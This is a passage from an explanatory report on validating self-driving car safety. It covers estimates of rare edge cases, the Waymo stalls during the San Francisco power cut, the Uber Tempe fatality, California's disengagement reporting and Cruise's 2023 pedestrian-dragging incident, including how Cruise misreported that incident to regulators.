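Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of types seemed to make no difference. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the simulation runs until every type has appeared, including those already on the list, and sorting more finely creates some very rare types. In a set of 9,841 recordings, a category with a single member has a measured frequency of about one in 10,000, so waiting for it takes about 30,000 draws. The invented city in the table also has rare types, and its requirement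 jumps in the same way. When the imaginary type is the rarest, at one in 100,000, the number of categories hardly matters.

The Good-Turing estimate depends even more on how engineers sort events into kinds. Suppose ten of the 40 kinds seen once are animals on the road, such as a goose or a goat. If the engineers put them all under "animal", a kind they have seen many times, the estimate falls from 4% to 3%. If they instead separate events by exact time, weather and street, all 1,000 may be unique, which would raise the estimate to 100%.

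For finding failures, two events should ideally count as the same kind if one fix would handle both. Whether it would depends on the software, so engineers can't tell just by looking at the road. A child in a yellow raincoat and a construction worker could both expose the same weakness in handling yellow clothing, though most people would put them in different categories. A software update can also change how events are sorted. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which one software version changes lanes too close to another car, while a more cautious version doesn't change lanes at all.

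Any catalogue is also limited to what its makers chose to record. Roßberg and colleagues used only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a mattress in the road could not have a category of its own. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp ask whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain. Roßberg and colleagues object that this approach relies on tags experts define in advance, so it can't detect a scenario that no tag describes.

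### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover unknown ones so they can fix those too. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the standard covers known hazardous scenarios in Clause 10, the search for unknown ones in Clause 11 and the remaining risk in Clause 12.

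The standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets their acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence", as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). They don't have to find every unknown hazard, but they must estimate both how often unknown scenarios occur and how much harm they do. Good-Turing can help estimate the frequency, but not the harm. A count of crashes per mile captures both, but requires the long distances RAND calculated.

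Before release, developers must also plan how to monitor the system once it is in use. Betschinske and colleagues say this monitoring can include checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

### When many cars stop at once

Robotaxi companies handle many edge cases through remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car without steering it. Koopman sees this as an admission that the companies can't train for everything. Remote assistance works only if the car detects that it needs help and the assistant understands the scene, has enough time and makes the right decision. The company must also have enough assistants available, which is easier when cars run into trouble at different times.

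On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up and some waited in the road. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

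ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

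Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Suppose all 70 were available to 800 cars and each request took one minute. If every car sent a request after every 20 minutes of driving, about 40 cars would be standing still at any moment, all of them getting help. If every car sent one after every five minutes, the assistants couldn't keep up, and about 450 cars would be standing still. With 80 cars sending requests that often, about 13 would be standing still at any moment, and none would have to wait for an assistant. A small pilot could therefore go through the same power cut without revealing the problem.

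A dark signal was a familiar event that the cars usually handled, so a Good-Turing estimate would not have counted it as new. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black wrote that a company arguing it can fix each edge case before a similar one causes harm must allow for the same edge case affecting many cars at once. During a power cut, hundreds of cars can meet the problem before anyone can write a fix.

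More than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated road. Gioino (2026) says some were trapped for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without saying what had failed and reported no injuries, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars being hit from behind. If the police were right, a fault in something the cars shared was enough to stop them, whereas San Francisco's trouble began with an event outside the cars.

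Other events have since stopped several Waymos at a time in San Francisco. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. In November, floods stopped more Waymos.

Crash rates barely reflect such failures, because a stalled car that nobody hits doesn't appear in NHTSA's crash reports, even if it blocks an ambulance. The figure of nearly 1,600 stoppages came from data that Waymo filed with a California regulator and tried to keep confidential as a trade secret.

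After the power cut, Waymo gave its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce requests for remote help in the next power cut, but an earthquake could cause a surge for other reasons. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says regulators should require proof that the cars would handle one properly. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations. Outsiders could make a rough check if they knew how many cars share each assistant and how often the cars send requests, but at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars.

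## Testing with a safety driver: Uber's Tempe crash and California's disengagement reports

A safety driver can prevent a crash only if they notice the problem in time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor data and video. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes failures in the software's design, the operator's supervision of the car and the way Uber ran its tests. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. Better software or the emergency braking system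 that came with the car might also have prevented it.

### The design failure

The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's sensors and software, was driving itself at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a lit road. The woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The table shows how the software then classified her and where it predicted she would go.

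| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
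| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never predicted that the woman would keep walking across the road. To predict an object's path, it combined the object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated her as a new object. One position is not enough to calculate a speed or direction, so the software often predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a track, it predicted that she would travel along the traffic lane.

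Classifying her correctly would not have fully solved the problem, because the software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing. It could predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. If the software had kept her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, it could have calculated that something was moving into the car's lane, even without identifying it.

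At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was expected to take over if the danger was real, but the car gave no warning when this delay began.

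Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

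A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash, because most of the time for avoiding it had passed before the software registered an emergency. When the delay began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. If it had started braking at once and the woman had still been in its path, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay and allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to the low 20s.

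The Volvo also had its own system to detect pedestrians and brake, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake controls had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, the car missed her because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

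Volvo stood to benefit from that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### The failure of supervision

The operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The last long glance began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it. The operator started steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked only afterwards.

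The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight among the contributing factors.

Research cited by the NTSB found that people monitoring an automated system miss more of its failures when it fails less often, a pattern known as automation complacency. The Uber operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. As a car improves, its safety driver has to take over less often and may become less ready to do so, and worse at catching the car's remaining mistakes.

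### The failure of the test programme

Until about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver so that it could run more cars, and provided a tablet to make recording easier. The change removed a second person who could notice a hazard and gave the driver a reason to look away from the road.

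A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation, so it probably missed others. The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed video of the operator involved in the Tempe crash.

Uber already knew that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber used moving dummies to train operators for them. But the company relied on operators to handle the hazard instead of making the software anticipate it.

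Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning of the Tempe crash. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The record didn't show how often an operator had prevented something worse. Arizona didn't ask for that information, since it required no application or safety plan for tests with a person in the car.

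Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the Tempe crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. By the time NTSB published its findings, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. IIHS counts the crash as one of two that were enough to shut down a self-driving programme, though Uber did not agree to sell its self-driving division until December 2020.

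### Injuries to test drivers

Braking too readily can also hurt people. In 2026, the news site TechCrunch analysed injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, the records showed at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox test cars during 2024 and 2025.

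BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, recorded 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after a car braked without explanation. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, the cars often braked for debris that wasn't there. Zoox contractors also described software shutdowns that stopped the car suddenly. Test drivers told TechCrunch that Zoox's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard as of July 2026.

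Calculating an injury rate from these counts requires knowing how far the cars drove. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose as companies, especially Waymo, expanded into new cities and drove more test miles, so the cars may not have become more dangerous per mile. The records are also incomplete because employers have to report only certain injuries.

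NHTSA's crash reports don't fill this gap, since they leave out braking that causes no collision. They do cover injuries to test drivers caused by other people. For example, The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind* describes a crash on a Los Angeles freeway in May 2024. Waymo said the other car was travelling at about 86 mph and that its test driver reported back pain. Waymo's report to NHTSA lists the worst injury as serious, while the police described both drivers' injuries as mild to moderate. Such differences matter when a company has few serious injuries to count.

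Uber intended its one-second delay to prevent the kind of false braking that injured these drivers. If engineers make a car brake on weaker evidence, it will probably stop for more real pedestrians, but also for more debris that isn't there. They can reduce both missed pedestrians and false braking only by improving the evidence, for example with better perception or by tracking objects for longer.

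### What California counted

California required companies testing with safety drivers to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control, but companies had to report only those in which the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Switching to manual control to park at the end of a shift, for example, didn't count.

Sometimes the software detects a problem and hands over control. Sometimes the driver takes over when the software has reported no problem, and someone at the company must then decide whether the takeover was necessary for safety. Suppose two companies each test identical cars on the same streets for 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, while the other tells them to wait to see whether the car corrects the problem. The first company may record 50 disengagements and the second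 10, even though the second company's tests are more dangerous.

Differences in routes make comparisons even harder. A car that drives the same quiet suburban loop every day will need less help than one crossing central San Francisco at rush hour. A company can also reduce its disengagement rate by avoiding roadworks, or raise it by seeking out difficult streets, which would be a better way to find failures.

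Some rankings also relied on very few events. In the reports for 2019, Baidu averaged 18,050 miles per disengagement and Waymo 13,219, but Baidu had only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had 110 in 1.45 million. The 95% confidence interval for Baidu runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so its lead could have been luck even if both companies had counted disengagements the same way and driven the same roads.

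California is now replacing these reports. On 28 April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the approval of new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must report system failures that affect the driving task, rather than disengagements. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, stakeholders wanted this change to avoid overreporting of routine takeovers unrelated to safety. The DMV says in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that the new measure should capture more meaningful safety risks.

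Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that companies must report collisions and vehicles that become immobilised. The exact duties depend on the permit and on whether the car needs a driver. Reports of immobilised cars should make events like San Francisco's power cut more visible.

The new measure could still miss important takeovers if companies interpret "system failure" narrowly. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the Tempe crash. It discarded its track of the woman and delayed braking, as Uber had designed it to. If an attentive operator had braked in time, the old rule would have covered the takeover because safety required it. Under the new measure, a company might argue that the takeover didn't count because nothing had failed.

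### Replaying a disengagement

When a safety driver takes over, engineers cannot see what the car would have done next. To find out, they can rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the software keep driving from the moment the driver took control. If the simulated car hits something, the takeover probably prevented a crash, but the driver may have been overcautious if the car stops smoothly. Engineers can then concentrate on the takeovers that were needed.

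Waymo's 2020 study *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* applied this method to 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. From simulations, Waymo predicted that another 29 would have happened if the drivers had not taken over. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, but in eight of them an airbag had gone off or probably would have.

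Waymo's cars had about 3 actual contacts per million miles. Including the simulated contacts raises the rate to 7.7, so by Waymo's own estimate the safety drivers prevented more than 60% of the contacts. A company that used its supervised crash record to forecast driverless performance would have been far too optimistic. Tesla's supervised miles have the same problem, because customers do much of the watching.

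The distance was also too short to show much about serious injuries. At the national rate in Scanlon and colleagues' benchmarks, human drivers would average about 0.7 crashes with a suspected serious injury or death over 6.1 million miles, so they would have roughly an even chance of having none.

As in any simulation, the result depends on how the simulated road users behave. If the software would have pulled out in front of a van, whether they crash depends on how attentive the simulated van driver is. Replaying takeovers also can't reveal dangerous moments in which nobody took over and luck prevented a crash.

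Engineers use the same technique to check repairs. Uber reran the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. In the simulation, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the failure in that scene, but weaker evidence that the software would cope with other scenes, because the engineers already knew what it had to handle in this one.

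### Predicting the next disengagement

Waymo's disengagements became rarer over the years. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) tried to project that trend into the future from 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. They used software reliability growth models, which extrapolate the fall in failures as programmers fix faults. Butler and Finelli had considered this shortcut for aircraft software.

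One of these, the Goel–Okumoto model, assumes that the expected number of failures by mile t is

a × (1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the total number of failures that will ever occur, and b determines how quickly they appear. The failure rate falls exponentially towards zero as the supply of faults runs out. The Musa–Okumoto model instead uses

(1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt)

where λ₀ is the initial failure rate and θ determines how quickly it falls. This total has no upper limit, so failures keep coming, though ever more slowly. The Goel–Okumoto model gave the more optimistic forecasts for Waymo. That is what one would expect if the cars faced a heavy tail of rare problems, which a model with a fixed supply of faults would underestimate.

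Zhao and colleagues chose among eight models by how accurately each predicted the distance to the next disengagement, given the earlier ones. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so they placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated the process to see how much the placement affected the results.

They also corrected for each model's past bias, which they call recalibration. If a model repeatedly gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will come within a certain distance, but this happens 50% of the time, its predicted chance is too low, and recalibration replaces the 30% with 50%. In general, if F(x) is the model's predicted chance of a disengagement within x miles, the corrected chance is G(F(x)), where G is a curve that matches predicted chances to the frequencies observed so far.

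Recalibration brought the models' predictions much closer together. Zhao and colleagues compared the models' accuracy by how much probability each had assigned to the distances that actually occurred. After the 400th disengagement, four of the five models they show were about equally accurate, and all four were more accurate than Goel–Okumoto. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

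A forecast like this helps a company decide how much driving to schedule and how many engineers it will need to investigate disengagements. If disengagements occur at random, a median of 7,500 miles between them means an average of about 10,800, because the average is the median divided by ln 2. A fleet driving 100,000 miles next month should then expect about nine disengagements.

### Why the trend doesn't prove safety

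Disengagements depend on the driver as well as the car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a later paper by the same researchers, points out that drivers take over unnecessarily when they don't trust the car and fail to take over when they don't notice a danger. Both tendencies can change as the car improves.

Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and its safety drivers catch 95 of them. An improved version makes only 60, but the drivers have become complacent and catch 48. Disengagements fall by about half, while uncaught mistakes rise from 5 to 12. In the extreme case, a driver who never looks up from a phone will record hardly any disengagements until the car crashes.

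If regulators or investors reward a low disengagement rate, companies also have a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer would lower the published rate but make testing more dangerous.

Even with a perfect count of dangerous mistakes, a growth model can't show that a software update has made the cars worse until new failures occur. If a fleet had averaged 10,800 miles between disengagements and an update made them ten times as common, its operator would probably notice within a few thousand miles. But the operator might not discover that an update had made a rare fatal failure ten times as common until someone died.

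A company would need a sound argument that every update makes hazardous failures rarer before it could base a safety claim on the trend. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet devised such an argument and that it may not be feasible. They think growth models could still supply starting estimates for conservative Bayesian inference, which combines road miles with earlier evidence. But engineers would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the log and add the dangerous moments that both the car and the driver missed.

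## Cruise's driverless expansion in San Francisco

Without a safety driver, a company can see how its car performs alone, but nobody in the car can correct its mistakes. Cruise, which General Motors had bought in 2016, began driving without safety drivers in San Francisco in 2021. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian just after another car had hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the robotaxi service never reopened.

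### Permits and early warnings

In California, the DMV decides whether a company's cars may drive without a human supervising, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers in them and charge fares. Cruise's *One Million Driverless Miles* (2023) dates the company's first driverless ride to November 2021. In June 2022, the commission's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) let Cruise charge for driverless rides on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Cruise also gained permission to give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour, and in December 2022 it applied to charge for those too.

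San Francisco's transport agencies objected. Between late May and the end of December 2022, 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had also blocked buses and trams, obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, run over a fire hose and driven into an emergency scene. The city asked the commission to keep the paid service out of downtown and rush hour, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps.

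The California Public Utilities Commission approved Cruise's request on 10 August 2023, by three votes to one according to *Driverless taxis get the green light in San Francisco* (Carey, 2023). The commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) describes the conflicts with emergency crews as hazardous, but treats the city's examples as anecdotes that could not change the decision. The commission's rules required a complete plan for passenger safety but set no standard for how well the cars had driven. The commission left the cars' technical safety to the DMV and did not limit the size of the fleet.

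The city had also calculated that Cruise's cars were in injury crashes much more often than average drivers. The commission rejected this calculation for two sound reasons. It covered only six months and about 790,000 miles, and it compared San Francisco's streets with a national average. But Cruise's report of only five crashes under its paid driverless permit, none with injuries, was no stronger as evidence, and the commission found it encouraging.

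About a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV then asked Cruise to scale back its operations (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*).

### Cruise's crash-rate comparison

Cruise's own figures looked much better than the city's. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, working with GM and Cruise, had tracked human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco over 5.6 million miles between 2016 and 2018. Instruments in the cars detected crashes, including minor ones that drivers might never have reported. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports 64.9 crashes per million miles.

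Cruise compared this with its first million driverless miles, completed in February 2023 and nearly all driven in San Francisco. The table shows the reductions reported in Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) and the number of Cruise crashes each reduction implies.

| Crashes counted | Human ride-hail drivers, per million miles | Cruise's reported reduction | Cruise crashes implied |
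|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.9 | 65% | 23 |
| Those to which the driver or car contributed most | 32.5 | 94% | 2 |
| Those with a meaningful risk of injury | 11.8 | 74% | 3 |

Cruise had recorded 36 collisions, but its cars can detect the tap of a hand, so it tried to count only contacts that the study of human drivers would also have picked up. To compare responsibility, Cruise assumed that human drivers were the main contributors to half of their crashes, but it judged its own cars' crashes one by one.

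The injury comparison is based on about three Cruise crashes. Three crashes in a million miles give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8 per million miles, so the true reduction could have been from 25% to 95%, even if the human rate were known exactly.

The choice of benchmark mattered at least as much. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* gives a much lower crash rate for Uber drivers, and Cruise's driverless cars crashed at nearly four times that rate.

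### The collision of 2 October 2023

The most detailed account is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for Cruise and GM, and the engineering consultancy Exponent supplied a technical annex.

At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan to its left set off across Market Street on a green light. A woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise software predicted that she would leave the car's lane in time, so the car kept accelerating. Koopman points out that the car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, which may have broken California's rule on approaching people in crosswalks.

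The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan then crossed. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's path, so it didn't detect that the two were about to collide. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. It sent the command to brake 0.25 seconds before impact because something was in the road ahead, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

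Exponent calculated that to miss the pedestrian, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. If the software had treated the Nissan's collision as a reason to brake, it would have had about two seconds to react. Exponent concluded that the crash may have been unavoidable even then, which seems inconsistent with its own figures. People typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so most human drivers would probably have hit her too.

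The car's behaviour after the impact is harder to defend. It stopped after 1.8 seconds, then set off again less than a tenth of a second later. Cruise had programmed several responses to a collision. In this case, the car would make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but pull over in the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a side impact. The software classified the impact by where it had tracked the object just before contact. The lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

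The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. It drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph while one of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs. It stopped because one wheel's speed readings no longer matched those of the other wheels, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have driven up to 100 feet.

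Cruise had assumed that the software would correctly locate the person after a crash. If the pedestrian had been lying beside the car, pulling over might have been reasonable. But the design let the car move without confirming that nobody was underneath it and without waiting for a remote assistant, who connected within five seconds and found it already pulling over. Better recognition would not have helped, since Cruise's rules already treated any unidentified object as a possible pedestrian. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stalled robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly.

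### Could a crash rate have revealed the flaw?

The flaw could appear only after a moving Cruise car had hit someone. In the million miles Cruise used for its comparison, five collisions involved pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside a vehicle, and the Cruise car was stationary in all five. The published rates therefore could not show how the car would behave after running a person over.

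Quinn Emanuel describes the October collision as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise's driving. If such collisions happen about once every five million miles, the first million miles had only an 18% chance of including one.

Even if such a collision had occurred, the flaw might not have shown up in the rates, because the collision would have added one to the total whether the car stayed put or drove on. Cruise would probably not have counted it among the crashes to which its car contributed most, because the Nissan's driver had hit the woman first. A flaw like this can also stay hidden longer in a car that is better at avoiding people.

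On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had fixed the flaw. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall safety record didn't justify a shutdown, and Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case". The fleet kept driving with the flaw for another three weeks.

### What Cruise told regulators

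By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned that the car had dragged the woman. The company's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the whole collision and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended around the moment of impact. It also kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately afterwards, which senior communications staff knew was wrong.

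At meetings with NHTSA and the DMV that day, Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event rather than describe it. They didn't mention the dragging. Cruise's staff say a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and DMV officials say they never saw the car move again. City police, fire and transport officials saw the video clearly that afternoon, noticed the movement and asked about it.

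NHTSA received the full video within hours. The Standing General Order requires written reports to describe what happens after a crash, but Cruise's first two left out the dragging, so nobody could have found the defect by reading them.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM. The firm did not interview the regulators, and it heard secondhand that one employee was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

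The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise then halted driverless service in every city and recalled the software in 950 cars. According to NHTSA, Cruise said a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was.

The fines were small. Cruise offered the commission $75,000 to settle its case but ended up paying $112,500. It paid NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. Smart Cities Dive reported in early 2024 that the Justice Department was also investigating. That November, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. The admission makes it harder to see the omissions as mere misjudgement.

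The commercial damage was far greater. Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it.

### Did staged deployment work?

Cruise's gradual expansion arguably did find the failure before wider deployment. Cruise was still small, and one severe injury in more than five million miles exposed the flaw. Cruise had a software fix within about a month, and the DMV was able to take every driverless Cruise car off California's roads in a day. Slower growth might only have delayed the discovery, because a smaller fleet would have taken longer to meet such a collision. It is also unclear whether the collision depended on the August approval. It happened half an hour before the old permit would have allowed paid rides, but Cruise could already give free driverless rides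 at that time.

The pace of Cruise's expansion supports the case that it outran the evidence. GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles in California in 2023* (2024) reports that Cruise had driven up to 5 million driverless miles by late October 2023. Cruise had therefore driven up to four times as far in the eight months since February as in the 15 months before. It expanded while its cars were still getting in the way of fire crews and its evidence on injuries was based on about three crashes. The commission's minimum requirements concerned passengers, so Cruise didn't have to show what its car would do after hitting someone outside it.

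NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars took enough care near pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two of which had been reported only on social media.

The stages limited the harm, but there is less evidence that they helped expose the flaw. The DMV found out what had gone wrong despite Cruise's briefing, and Cruise kept its cars running after its own engineers had raised the problem. A regulator can't use one stage to judge whether a company is ready for the next if the company leaves out what went wrong.

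Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early and that one could have prevented the dragging. That is very likely true, but a driver who held the brake after the impact would also have hidden the flaw. More supervised miles would probably not have revealed it. Track tests with a dummy on the ground in front of the car might have, and Cruise could have run them before it removed the drivers.

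## Waymo's staged expansion and its crash record

Waymo was already running driverless cars in San Francisco when California suspended Cruise, and it kept expanding. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, more than 50 times Cruise's driverless total.

### Removing the driver, one city at a time

Waymo began in Phoenix with very little driverless driving. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues counted 65,000 driverless miles there in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020, about 1% of the driving they studied. According to IIHS, members of the public could ride in driverless Waymos in Phoenix from 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a small service in Austin in 2024.

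The table shows Waymo's driverless miles in those years, from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full paper on the insurance institute's findings.

| Year | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74,000 | | | |
| 2021 | 328,000 | | | |
| 2022 | 454,000 | 70,000 | | |
| 2023 | 6.5 million | 2.5 million | 140,000 | |
| 2024 | 20.9 million | 13.5 million | 5.0 million | 555,000 |

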